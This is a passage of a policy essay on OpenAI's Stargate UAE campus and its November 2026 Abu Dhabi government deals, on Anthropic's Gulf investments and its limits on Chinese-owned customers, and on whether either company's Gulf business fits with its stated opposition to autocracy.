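The partners have talked mainly about running models there. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Stargate UAE* that the site could serve users within 2,000 miles, an area with up to half the world's population. OpenAI's guiding principles for its work with foreign governments include keeping the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. But the announcement does not rule out training in Abu Dhabi, and 100,000 chips would be enough for a serious attempt. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a quarter as many, and those were much slower.

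The safeguards OpenAI has announced for its data centres abroad are meant to stop theft. In its security note, OpenAI promised hardware-backed protection, strong cryptography and a "zero-trust" design, which checks every user and device, even those already inside the network. OpenAI also warned that some advanced models might be too risky to deploy in certain places, so it may withhold its strongest models from Abu Dhabi. The note does not restrict what an Emirati agency with a valid contract may ask a model to do, and it does not provide for an outside auditor.

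The safeguards also made no provision for war. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces published a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters article in the Straits Times, reported that the UAE was redesigning the five-gigawatt campus as a network of sites across the country, with air defences and some underground buildings. Officials were considering putting the most sensitive data, including the military's, inside mountains. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned.

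The $30 billion first phase was due to go ahead with some added protection. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported that in late October G42 still expected the first 200 megawatts to start operating in 2026 but had given no date. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that G42's subsidiary Khazna has now finished the two buildings for that stage and is beginning to commission them, which involves testing power, cooling and equipment before customers move in. At the start of December 2026, the first stage was built but apparently not yet in service.

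### The November 2026 agreements in Abu Dhabi

OpenAI began selling to the Emirati state without waiting for the cluster. On 2 November 2026 Altman met the crown prince of Abu Dhabi, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed, who watched the signing of four agreements. They cover government, energy, investment and a five-year partnership with a G42 company. Most public information about the agreements comes from Abu Dhabi's own announcements, including the state news agency text in Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026).

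Under the government agreement, Abu Dhabi is converting some of its policies and regulations into a form AI systems can read, so that a model can help officials check applications for permits and certificates. The emirate calls this Machine-Readable Government. The first pilot, on food imports, is running at the Abu Dhabi Agriculture and Food Safety Authority.

Suppose a company wants to import frozen chicken, and the rules require a health certificate, a minimum remaining shelf life and a label in Arabic. Officials would first write each requirement as a condition that software can test. The model would then check the company's documents against each condition and give the official a list of what passed and what failed, with the rule behind each result. The official would approve or refuse the shipment. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*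 that, according to Abu Dhabi, every assessment is traceable in this way and officials make the final decision.

This is a mild use of AI, and it could help applicants, because an importer who can see which rule a shipment broke is better placed to challenge an arbitrary refusal. But the method works for any written rule, and it would apply repressive rules just as efficiently. An official could use it to check a residence permit, a media licence or an application to hold a public meeting.

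The promise of a human decision also depends on how much time the human has. Essaid (2026), in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, reports that the partnership began early in 2026 and is meant to cut processing times from days to minutes. Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement, which runs the project, plans to make AI agents part of its workforce. In its July 2026 principles on national security work, OpenAI warned that human reviewers may defer to a system's output or lack the time to assess it. A mistaken refusal of frozen chicken is easy to put right, but the same failure of review would do far more damage in decisions about people.

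OpenAI runs its model on chips inside the UAE through a service it calls "inference residency", which it offers in only two other places, the United States and Europe. Prompts, files and conversations stay on processors in the country, although functions such as logging in and routing requests may still run elsewhere, according to Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users*. At launch the service supported only GPT-5.2. It is open to companies that build OpenAI's models into their own software and to public bodies, according to tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live*.

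Since Stargate UAE was apparently not yet in service, these chips must be in other Emirati data centres. OpenAI therefore already runs a model in the UAE, with whatever exposure of its weights that involves. It probably also keeps a good deal of control, because customers have to log in through systems abroad to use the local chips.

The other two agreements involve the state's finances more directly. Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, will use OpenAI's models to analyse investments, find opportunities and assess risks. ADNOC, the national oil company, will use them in its operations and in investment and commercial decisions, and the processing will also take place inside the UAE. G42's subsidiary Inception42 is a party to both agreements.

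Inception42 also signed the five-year agreement, under which it and OpenAI will promote AI in the UAE's government, businesses and schools. OpenAI will supply models and engineers, and Inception42 will add its own AI products and consultants. G42 is therefore both the builder of OpenAI's main data centre in the country and its partner in selling to the government. G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, so if OpenAI refused a request from an Emirati security agency, it might be refusing the chairman of its most important local partner.

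Demand is likely to grow quickly, because in April 2026 the UAE government set a target of using AI agents in half of its sectors, services and operations within two years. If the government reorganises its offices around OpenAI's models, it will find them hard to give up, so each side will depend on the other. But Abu Dhabi could switch to another American supplier more easily than OpenAI could find another Gulf customer of this size.

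### The UAE judged by OpenAI's March 2025 criteria

In March 2025 Lehane gave the White House three principles of democratic AI, tests for sorting countries into tiers, and a list of security requirements for data centres. OpenAI proposed these as US policy and did not promise to apply them to its own customers. It is still fair to judge OpenAI's later deals by them, because they set out which countries the company thought should get American AI and on what terms.

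The UAE partly meets the test of a free market. Several American companies compete there, but the ruling family oversees many of the main domestic buyers and investors. A private Emirati AI company would also have to compete with one chaired by the president's brother.

People in the UAE use AI heavily. OpenAI promised in 2025 to make ChatGPT available nationwide, and it says its user base there tripled in a year. Emirati law limits what people may say with it by making it a crime to ridicule the state or its institutions online. OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* promises that adapting ChatGPT for a country will not change the balance of facts, and that users will see a notice when the law has forced ChatGPT to leave something out. A user in the UAE might therefore learn that an answer is incomplete, and why, without learning what is missing.

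**No government use of AI to amass power and control citizens.** The UAE is least able to pass this test. In 2021 three former American intelligence and military personnel paid about $1.7 million to settle US criminal charges over hacking they had done for the UAE government. Reuters had reported that the hacking programme's targets included human rights activists. This was conventional hacking rather than AI, and the food import checks are nothing like it. But the case is evidence of what the government has been willing to do with technology and foreign experts, and the UAE has no elected legislature that could stop it from using AI in the same way.

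The UAE passes the looser version of this test, which requires only an alliance with the United States, because Washington now treats it much like a close ally for export purposes. The stricter version requires a commitment to democratic AI, meaning that a country must deploy AI in ways that promote more freedom for its citizens. Faster permits save people time but do not give them more political freedom. In his statement on the November agreements, Altman spoke of a shared commitment to "safety, accessibility and responsible innovation" and did not mention democracy.

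**A low risk of diversion.** The Foundation for American Innovation reports that US intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 had allegedly supplied Huawei with technology that the Chinese military later used to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. If the allegation is true and the technology was American, the UAE belongs in Lehane's middle tier, for countries with a record of diversion, regardless of its conduct since.

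The UAE seems to have distanced itself from China in AI. G42 broke with Chinese firms, and the UAE as a whole agreed to cut its AI ties with China. Interconnected's *AI in the United Arab Emirates* reports that some Emirati organisations have told their engineers not to use Chinese open models, which was more than the writer expected. But CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* asked what the government was doing about technology companies other than G42, and urged American officials to remember that the UAE has an interest in hedging between the US and China.

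**Security requirements for data centres.** If the UAE keeps its promises on China, it will meet much of Lehane's list, but two items are harder. Lehane suggested that companies headquartered in top-tier countries should control the data centres. G42 could satisfy that only if the UAE were in the top tier or if American investors took control, as Emirati officials have promised. He also suggested forbidding military and intelligence missions on behalf of "human rights violators". The UAE is considering where on the wider campus to keep its military's data, so whoever applied that rule would have to decide whether the Emirati security services count as violators.

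Together, these criteria put the UAE in the middle tier at best, where an Abu Dhabi company could still have bought advanced chips. The third democratic principle is a bigger problem for OpenAI than the tiers, because no amount of data centre security would satisfy it.

### OpenAI's case for the deals

OpenAI presents its work with the UAE as a way of spreading democratic AI. When it launched its programme for foreign governments, OpenAI (2025) defined this as AI that "protects and incorporates long-standing democratic principles". Its examples included its March principle about government control. Two weeks later it announced the UAE as its first partner. In Fox Business' *Trump enlists OpenAI to help launch first installment of Stargate Project*, Lehane described Stargate UAE as a chance to build AI within "democratic rails".

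The phrase fits the supplier better than the customer. An American company subject to American law will run the models, and the UAE will not be building on a Chinese system that Beijing might control. This matters for the United States and probably for the UAE's own security, but who built the model the police use matters much less to an Emirati dissident.

OpenAI has given other reasons for the project. OpenAI developed it with the US government, which wanted it. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* lists replacing Chinese technology with American technology and opening new markets among Washington's aims in the Gulf deals. The UAE also agreed to invest in American data centres. OpenAI says the people of the UAE will benefit from better health, education, energy and transport services. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a panel in May 2025 that OpenAI wanted to work with each country according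 to its needs (Fortune, 2025).

The argument for this is reasonable. The UAE has money, energy and several willing suppliers, so a competitor would very likely have taken OpenAI's place if it had refused. An American company operating there may also be able to refuse the government's worst requests, which nobody could do if the government ran an open model on its own chips. The ability to refuse only helps if OpenAI can see what its customers are doing and is willing to lose business over it.

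OpenAI came closest to acknowledging the difficulty in July 2026, when it wrote in its national security principles that some important American allies or partners "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". For those countries, strategic alignment may count but should not be decisive, and OpenAI will also consider human rights, oversight and the risks of the particular use. It will not support mass domestic surveillance for any partner, and it may suspend or end a partnership over persistent violations.

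These commitments are stronger than anything in the 2025 note on security, but they cover only national security and law enforcement, so they do not apply to checking import permits. OpenAI has made a similar distinction in choosing its partners. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) names Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and several European partners for work on cyber defence, but no Gulf state. The company seems to regard the UAE as a suitable customer for civilian government services but has not announced it as a security partner. Civilian and security work are hard to separate in the UAE, where the national security adviser chairs the company that helps deliver the civilian services.

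### Claude in the Gulf

Anthropic does not appear to have signed anything comparable with a Gulf government, or to have a data centre project there. In his July 2025 memo, Amodei planned to sell services in the region without building anything there. The host country gains least from this arrangement, because Anthropic can close accounts from San Francisco and Emirati officials have no physical access to its chips.

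Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude to their own cloud customers, and Amazon has data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, including the three that Iranian attacks damaged. It is unclear whether any of these companies runs Claude on chips in the Gulf. A cloud company can offer a model to customers of a local data centre while sending their requests to chips in another country, so listing Claude as available in the UAE would not show that it runs there.

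If a cloud partner runs Claude in Abu Dhabi, a copy of Claude's weights is stored there, even if Anthropic has built nothing in the country. The partner would control the building and the chips, which is better from Amodei's point of view than control by a state company, but the host government would still control the police and the power grid. The July 2026 export rule makes this the easier route, because it exempted the three cloud companies, but not Anthropic, from chip licences.

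Anthropic's opposition to large data centres in the Gulf has softened, at least in Amodei's public statements. In his January 2026 essay he advised "caution", which is milder than the objection in his private memo. He has not withdrawn that objection, and may have chosen milder words because the essay was public.

Stargate UAE is the obvious case for that caution because it is very large and a state-backed company is building the site. It might still satisfy what Anthropic asked the Commerce Department for in April 2025. Anthropic wanted Washington to require an agreement with a high-risk host country at 50,000 chips, and the project's first 200 megawatts would hold about twice that many. The US and the UAE have an agreement, and the UAE has promised to cut its AI ties with China. But Anthropic also wanted safeguards against smuggling and remote use by Chinese customers, and the governments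 have not published enough of the terms to show whether the agreement includes them.

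## Whether the two stances can be held together

A company can consistently ask Washington to keep chips from China while doing business with Abu Dhabi, unless its reason for wanting the controls also counts against the business. If it wants them because China is America's main rival, it can deal with a friendly monarchy as long as the chips do not reach China. But if its reason is that no autocracy should control powerful AI, then any deal that gives an autocracy some of that control is inconsistent with that reason.

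Anthropic and OpenAI have each cited both rivalry with China and opposition to autocracy, so the rivalry alone does not show that either company is consistent. Three arguments might still reconcile their Gulf business with opposition to autocracy: that taking Gulf money is different from supplying the Gulf with compute, that a company may do something legal while asking for it to be banned, and that American technology keeps Gulf states from turning to China. A company's motives for making these arguments do not affect whether they are sound.

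### Money is not compute

A fund that owns 1 per cent of an AI company profits if the shares rise, but it gets no chips, no model weights and no building it could seize. Surveillance, autonomous weapons and propaganda all need computing power, and a passive stake does not supply any. Export controls are also meant to stop a state from spending its profit on Nvidia's processors without the US government's permission.

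Hosting data centres gives a government a different kind of leverage from owning shares. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), the Carnegie Endowment study that includes the financial model of data centres, explains that a host government can make the operator take on local partners, keep data in the country and share knowledge. It compares large hosts to the members of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. Even a single-digit share of the world's AI infrastructure would probably give a government or bloc real leverage if it could credibly threaten to take that infrastructure offline, which a shareholder cannot do by selling its stake.

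One objection is that profit is also a form of power. At the price CSIS gave for H100s, MGX's paper gain of about $20 billion on Anthropic would buy some 800,000 of them, and the licence requirement no longer stops some Emirati buyers. But Abu Dhabi was rich before it invested in Anthropic, and a shortage of licences held it back, so the extra profit probably adds little to the computing power it can get. The objection would be stronger against taking money from an autocracy that could not otherwise afford the chips.

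The hope of further funding is harder to dismiss. Biddle quotes Amodei telling staff that "we gain a very large benefit" from access to Gulf capital. The larger that benefit, the more an investor can ask for in return. Anthropic cannot claim both that it badly needs the money and that the money gives the investor no influence over it. Its best reply is that it could do without the next Gulf investment now that it is listed on the stock market.

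The distinction between money and compute also leaves out the use of a model, which an autocracy might want too. Biddle examined internet records showing that G42 and MGX had configured their servers to let staff use Anthropic's tools, including Claude. The records do not show what the staff used them for, though it was probably office work. Still, a state-backed company that rents Claude gets a capable AI system without owning a chip. Anthropic can cut off a customer who breaks its rules, but nobody can easily recall chips after delivery. Selling access is therefore less dangerous than hosting but riskier than selling shares.

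Anthropic can use this argument as long as it hosts nothing in the Gulf. If one of its cloud partners runs Claude on chips there, the argument defends the shares but not that arrangement. OpenAI can also use it to defend MGX's shareholding, but not to defend Stargate UAE or the model it already runs on chips in the country.

### Acting when there is no ban

Someone can consistently support higher taxes for everyone while paying only what the law requires. One person's extra payment would barely change the public finances, and that person would bear the whole cost. In his memo, Amodei made a similar case for taking Gulf money while competitors were taking it.

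A simple game shows when this reasoning works. Two AI companies must each decide whether to accept money from a Gulf fund. The points are invented, and the rules are as follows:

- If only one company accepts, it gains a lead worth 2 points and its rival loses 2. If both accept, neither gets ahead.
- The fund invests the same total whether one company accepts or both do, so an autocracy gains equally in either case.
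- Each company minds this. A strongly opposed company loses 3 points whenever the fund invests in either of them, and a weakly opposed company loses 1.

| What happens | Score if strongly opposed | Score if weakly opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Both refuse | 0 | 0 |
| It accepts, the rival refuses | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| It refuses, the rival accepts | −2 − 3 = −5 | −2 − 1 = −3 |
| Both accept | −3 | −1 |

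If the rival accepts, a strongly opposed company scores −5 by refusing and −3 by accepting. The autocracy gains either way, so refusing only loses the company ground to its rival. A ban on both would score 0 for the company, which is better than either. The company can therefore sincerely want a ban and still take the money until there is one.

A weakly opposed company also accepts, because −1 is better than −3, and it too would prefer a ban. The two companies act differently only if the rival refuses. The strongly opposed company then refuses as well, because 0 is better than −1. The weakly opposed company takes the money and the lead, because 1 is better than 0.

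The solution depends on how strongly the companies object. Two strongly opposed companies would not need a law, because each would keep a promise to stay out as long as the other did. A weakly opposed company would break that promise, so only a ban would keep it out. A company with no objection would score 0 whether both accepted or both refused, so it would have no reason to ask for a ban.

OpenAI already had Emirati backing when Amodei wrote his memo, so Anthropic would have made the same decision whether its opposition was strong or weak. A public offer to refuse Gulf money if competitors did the same would have been more revealing, particularly if they had accepted. Neither company appears to have made such an offer. An agreement would have needed at least three signatories, because MGX also owns part of xAI.

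The game also assumes that one company's refusal prevents no harm. If the fund could not invest all the money elsewhere, or would earn less there, refusing would prevent some harm. With the points above, a strongly opposed company should refuse alone if that would prevent more than two-thirds of the harm. MGX already had other AI companies to invest in, so a refusal by Anthropic would probably have prevented much less than that. But the threshold falls if the money matters less. If the lead were worth only half a point, preventing one-sixth of the harm would be enough. Gulf money seems to have mattered less to Anthropic than Amodei expected, so his argument was stronger when he made it than it looks in hindsight.

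Another difficulty for Anthropic is that the argument is meant for a company that wants a ban. In 2025 Anthropic asked for limits on chips and very large data centres abroad, but not on Gulf investment in AI companies. Its case would be stronger if it had publicly asked for a rule against the race for Gulf money that Amodei complained about in private.

OpenAI can hardly defend its data centre in Abu Dhabi by saying that it was reluctantly doing something it wanted the government to forbid, because it had asked Washington for looser limits on compute abroad.

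### What limit the argument leaves

In the game, a company whose rival accepts should accept too, whether the harm counts for 3 points or 3,000, because the harm will happen anyway. By the same reasoning, a company could sell tracking software to a secret police force if a competitor was ready to sell it instead, so this reasoning cannot be the whole of a company's ethics.

Amodei has applied similar reasoning to AI as a whole. He wrote in a January 2026 essay that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. Mowshowitz, in his reply *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agreed with him on export controls but objected that Amodei was committing himself to the race and ruling out most attempts to slow it because he expected others to go ahead regardless.

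Anthropic does not apply this reasoning everywhere. It runs classifiers, separate programs that detect and block answers that could help someone make a biological weapon. On some models they account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of serving users. Anthropic pays for them even though, as Amodei notes, some competitors have none and nothing obliges the others to keep theirs. He fears a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by dropping a safeguard and all of them end up worse off.

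The comparison with Gulf money is imperfect. One company's classifiers do some good even if other companies have none, because an attacker whom Claude refuses has one fewer capable model to try. A fund that Anthropic refuses can simply buy shares in a competitor. Still, the classifiers show that Anthropic accepts some burdens its competitors avoid, and that it wants a law requiring them to do the same.

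Anthropic's refusal to build data centres in the Gulf is a better test of whether the two stances can be held together. OpenAI is already helping to build one in Abu Dhabi, so the reasoning that permits Anthropic to take Emirati money would also permit it to build there. The absence of a ban does not support the refusal, which comes from Amodei's distinction between money and compute.

A limit is also more convincing if keeping it requires a sacrifice. Mowshowitz, writing about the lines democracies should draw around their own use of AI, said that drawing one "has to be a painful action if it's going to work". Anthropic's line on Gulf data centres may not have been very painful. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that, before the war with Iran, a typical 100-megawatt data centre would have been worth only about 3.5 per cent more over its lifetime in the UAE than in the United States,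 so a company that could find American sites gave up little by staying out. Refusing Gulf investment, however, looked expensive to Amodei at the time, and he decided not to refuse it.

### Keeping the Gulf away from China

OpenAI's main argument has to be that the Gulf states will build AI with some foreign partner, and that the partner should be the United States. Analysts were making this point before either company wrote to the Trump administration. The Washington Institute's November 2024 policy note *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf* warned that an overprotective American stance could drive Gulf countries to the markets of America's adversaries. On this view, export controls deny China chips, and sales to Abu Dhabi serve the same purpose by denying China customers, partners and a place to rent computing power.

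Anthropic accepts part of this argument. In May 2026 it too wanted American AI exports to keep Chinese suppliers out. Amodei had mocked a similar idea in January, when people used it to defend selling chips to China. The two positions are consistent, because selling to a rival's possible customers is different from selling to the rival. He would presumably still want conditions on sales to those customers, like the ones he proposed for his coalition in June.

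The weak point is still China's shortage of chips to export. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate Chinese production of AI chips at 1 to 4 per cent of American production in 2025 and expect 1 to 2 per cent in 2026. A Gulf state that Washington turned away could not have bought enough chips from Huawei for a project like Stargate UAE.

The controls themselves help keep Chinese supply small. In the worse of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, Huawei and Alibaba data centres running on older chips spread through poorer countries. China can spare those chips because its own companies have obtained American ones. If the controls worked, China would need its chips at home and would have fewer to offer the Gulf.

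The more a company believes the controls work, the less it should fear losing the Gulf to China. Altman's doubts about whether they work strengthen his case for selling to the Gulf but weaken OpenAI's earlier case for strict controls.

A Gulf state can help China without buying Chinese chips, by letting Chinese companies use its data centres or by passing on American technology. G42's break with its Chinese partners reduced that risk, even though Huawei could never have matched Nvidia. Chinese chip production will also grow, and a country that has built its government services on American models will be harder for China to win over later.

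A more serious objection is that all of this secures the Gulf's alignment with Washington but does nothing for the freedom of the people who live there. Freedom House gives the UAE 18 out of 100. Removing Huawei's equipment from G42 would not have protected the users of ToTok, a messaging app whose case Biddle recounts. The Emirati government used the app for covert surveillance, according to a 2019 report in the *New York Times*. The following year, a researcher at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital spying, linked the app to G42. An engineer who had worked at G42 later told WIRED that AI had analysed all of the app's voice, video and text chats for anything the government considered suspicious.

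An American-led system helps residents only as much as American officials and companies insist. Washington could attach conditions that would protect them, but it has shown little interest in doing so. The July 2026 rule required no promise about surveillance from the UAE. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) describes President Trump's approach to the region as transactional, aimed at "self-enrichment" and the dominance of American firms.

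OpenAI could reply that UAE residents would be worse off with a Chinese supplier. Anthropic's own statement that Chinese exports of surveillance technology have helped autocrats in other countries stifle dissent supports this reply. If OpenAI keeps its promise not to support mass domestic surveillance, and can detect violations, its presence could leave residents somewhat safer than Chinese systems would.

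It is less clear that residents would be safer than with fewer data centres of any kind. A government needs far less computing power to monitor a small population than a company needs to train a leading model, so a modest supply of Chinese chips might be enough for repression. This weakens the hope that scarcity would protect residents. It also weakens the case for building on the scale of Stargate UAE, because a much smaller site could keep Emirati ministries on American systems.

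OpenAI can therefore reconcile its Gulf business with a policy of containing China. To reconcile that business with opposition to autocracy, it has to show that its refusals protect people in practice. It has published rules for these refusals but no evidence yet of how it applies them in the UAE.

### A coalition that builds its own compute

Those who make the argument about China often add that American companies need the Gulf's energy, money and quick approvals because the United States cannot build enough data centres at home. Phillips-Robins and colleagues agree that the United States cannot build enough at home, but they propose a coalition of democracies that would build the infrastructure in one another's countries. The coalition would still work with the Gulf states but would not rely on them.

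They doubt that the Gulf could supply enough power anyway. The Gulf countries together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, against about 1,900 in India and 4,300 in the United States. China generated 9,500, but the United States, its main allies and India together generate well over that. The coalition would also have money. Norway's state pension fund alone is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund.

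What most of these countries lack is speed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the costs and revenues of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries and found that delay mattered more than electricity prices or taxes. A one-year delay cost an American site about $550 million, or 5.5 per cent of its lifetime value. Their estimates of the time from approval to the first running chips were:

| Country | Months |
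|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

The UAE is fast partly because officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI projects first. But its advantage is small enough that a war could remove it. In the paper's scenario for a short conflict, six months of delay, somewhat higher building costs and extra insurance put the UAE 1.7 per cent behind the United States. A year's delay, with still higher costs, puts it sixth, 7.8 per cent behind. By one estimate, the price of $100 million of war cover in the Gulf rose nineteenfold to $5 million after the fighting began.

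Democracies could close much of the gap by changing their own rules. India would move from fifth place to second if it built a year faster. Other remedies are mundane but could have large effects. Developers file many speculative requests for grid connections, and people in the industry told the researchers that developers drop two-thirds of these requests when they have to pay. The International Energy Agency calculates that if data centres could cut their demand for 1 per cent of the time, existing grids in the United States and the European Union could take on about 110 gigawatts more of them, 110 times the planned size of Stargate UAE.

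The coalition Carnegie proposes would be a loose network with no central body. Members would speed up approval of one another's investments and share research on AI safety. Export rules would favour them, as the diffusion rule favoured allies, though Phillips-Robins and colleagues would prefer Washington to negotiate the terms. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Amodei's proposal of June 2026 as an alliance of democracies walling themselves off from autocracies. A government could adopt both proposals, because Amodei's is mainly about who may have the chips and Carnegie's is mainly about where democracies should put their own.

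The allies are far behind the United States in building AI data centres. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025. That same month, the European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in its programme for large computing centres, but a year later nobody had started building any of them. Europe's publicly reported major AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than the one Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. Allies also have reason to doubt American reliability, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues concede, and some are making their own arrangements. France is planning a data centre venture with the UAE, backed by MGX and worth more than $30 billion. The chips would be in a democracy and some of the ownership in Abu Dhabi, much as with the American Stargate project, in which MGX has also invested.

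A coalition is a better response to the claim about supply than to the claim about China. If democracies built quickly, American companies would have less need of Abu Dhabi's land and power. But Abu Dhabi would still want AI, and might turn to China if the coalition refused to sell it any. The coalition's supporters need something to offer friendly autocracies, such as access to models running in democracies, or data centres just large enough to serve local customers. Amodei thinks data centres in such countries pose little risk unless they are very large, so his position would allow that.

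OpenAI would find it hard to defend a gigawatt in Abu Dhabi on those terms, because it has already shown that it can build quickly in a democracy. It had the first 147 megawatts at Abilene running in thirteen months. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were apparently still not in service more than eighteen months after the announcement. Stargate UAE may still be worth building as a way to bind the UAE to the United States.

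## Autocracy, China or commercial interest: which explanation fits the record

Amodei may be right that owning shares in an AI company is different from owning its computers, but he may still have wanted the Gulf's money for ordinary business reasons. The best evidence of each company's motives is what it did, when it did it, and what it was prepared to lose, because a sound argument for a decision does not show why a company made it.

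### What each explanation predicts

An American AI company could want to keep advanced chips out of China because China is an autocracy, because it is America's main rival, or because Chinese AI companies compete with American ones. We can therefore learn almost nothing about a company's motive from its support for controls on China. The Gulf monarchies are a better test because they are autocracies that are friendly to Washington and have money to invest.

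A company that opposes autocracy should want limits on what a Gulf state can do with powerful AI even if no chip leaks to China. It should ask for conditions on surveillance and repression, and object when a Gulf government misuses AI.

If a company's concern is China, it should ask Gulf states to stop chip smuggling, keep Chinese customers out of their data centres and cut ties with the Chinese military. It should have no objection to a state that does all this, and may well welcome it as a customer that Beijing has lost.

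If commercial interest explains a company's positions, those positions should follow its own deals, change when the deals change, and burden its competitors more than itself. A less specific prediction would fit any record, because a cynic can always say that a company gave up revenue to improve its reputation.

Companies and the people who run them can have several motives at once. The best evidence is actions in which the company gave something up and that only one of the explanations predicts.

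### Anthropic's limits on Chinese-owned customers

In September 2025, Anthropic gave up some revenue by barring companies controlled by owners from places such as China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, "regardless of where they operate", according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). The ban applies when such owners hold more than 50 per cent of a company, directly or indirectly. Anthropic already refused to serve companies based in those four countries, citing "legal, regulatory, and security risks", as RTÉ reported, but some Chinese groups had been getting round this through subsidiaries elsewhere.

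Anthropic's terms now forbid a Dubai company to use Claude if a Shenzhen firm owns 60 per cent of the company, but not if the firm owns 40 per cent. The rule apparently does not affect a company owned entirely by the government of Abu Dhabi. Press reports of the rule list no Gulf monarchy among the excluded places, and Amodei had told his staff that July that he was happy to sell Anthropic's services in the region.

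Anthropic gave several reasons for the rule, and they apply to the Gulf to different degrees. One was that governments can legally compel companies to share data and work with intelligence agencies, as The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* explains. That reason applies to Abu Dhabi at least as well as to China, because G42's chairman is also national security adviser and has little need for a law to get information from the company.

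Anthropic also feared that Chinese-owned companies would use distillation to speed up their AI development. This concern applies mainly to China, since distillation helps most where strong laboratories can use it. Its remaining concern was that subsidiaries might build products for "adversarial military and intelligence services and broader authoritarian objectives". The UAE is authoritarian, but Washington does not regard it as an adversary. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) likewise describes the aim as stopping a US adversary from advancing in AI.

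Russia, Iran and North Korea, the other countries on the list, have no companies near the frontier of AI, so their technical strength cannot be why Anthropic excludes them. American sanctions probably account for much of the list. Besides being autocracies, these three countries and China are all hostile to the United States. The rule therefore fits rivalry with China much better than it fits opposition to autocracy, if the first explanation also covers America's other adversaries.

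The rule also counts against a purely commercial explanation. An Anthropic executive put the effect on revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Semafor called this the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China, but OpenAI's products were already unavailable there. Anthropic's rule was new in that it was based on ownership, and it barred every company with a Chinese majority owner, in any industry. Self-protection could explain barring Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which all develop competing models, but not companies that have nothing to do with AI.

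That same month, the Qatar Investment Authority joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round. Five months later, MGX was discussing an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars. Revenue and investment are different, but the amounts are similar enough to make the comparison informative. Anthropic was willing to lose revenue on that scale because some customers were Chinese-owned, but it was not willing to turn down a similar amount of investment to avoid having an Emirati shareholder.

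Amodei argued that Anthropic should take Gulf money because competitors would take it if Anthropic refused. Similarly, a Chinese-owned company that lost access to Claude could probably have switched to another American model, but Anthropic barred such companies anyway. The ban did make Claude itself harder to copy, an effect no competitor could undo.

### Anthropic's record

In the table below, "fits" means that an explanation predicts what Anthropic did, and "conflicts" means that it predicts the opposite.

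| What Anthropic did | Opposition to autocracy | Rivalry with China | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for strict chip controls on China | Fits | Fits | Fits, because they hold back Chinese competitors |
| Lobbied against the wishes of Nvidia, one of its investors | Fits | Fits | Conflicts |
| Asked in April 2025 for conditions on large foreign data centres that covered only export controls, diversion and the Chinese military | Conflicts | Fits | Fits, because it had no such projects and OpenAI was seeking them |
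| Took Emirati and Qatari state investment | Conflicts, unless refusing would have changed nothing | No prediction | Fits |
| Built no data centres in the Gulf | Fits | Fits, if it feared leaks or a loss of the American lead | Little either way, because staying out was cheap |
| Barred customers with Chinese majority owners but not those with Gulf owners | Conflicts | Fits | Mostly conflicts |
| Proposed in June 2026 that access to chips depend partly on rejecting AI-powered repression | Fits | No prediction | Mixed: it risked offending MGX, but would have burdened OpenAI's Gulf projects |
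| Publicised a UAE-linked misuse of its AI in September 2026 | Fits | No prediction | Conflicts |

The chip controls on China do not show which explanation is right, because all three predict them. The dispute with Nvidia is evidence against only the commercial explanation. Anthropic's refusal of Saudi money in 2024 fits both the autocracy and China explanations, because Saudi Arabia is an autocracy and had close technology ties with Chinese firms.

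Anthropic's decision not to build in the Gulf is also ambiguous, and the company has given two different reasons for it. In a private memo, Amodei told staff that it was dangerous to give authoritarian governments key AI hardware. When WIRED published the memo in *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments*, company spokesperson Christopher Nulty said that "the supply chain of frontier AI model development should be on American soil" to preserve America's lead.

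The private reason is the better evidence of what Amodei thought, because he was writing for employees rather than officials in Washington. But many of those employees presumably disliked the idea of Gulf money and would have wanted to hear that the company still had limits. Both reasons lead to the same decision here. Separating them would take a case where they lead to different ones, such as an offer of cheap power from a Gulf state that could prove no Chinese customer would ever use the site.

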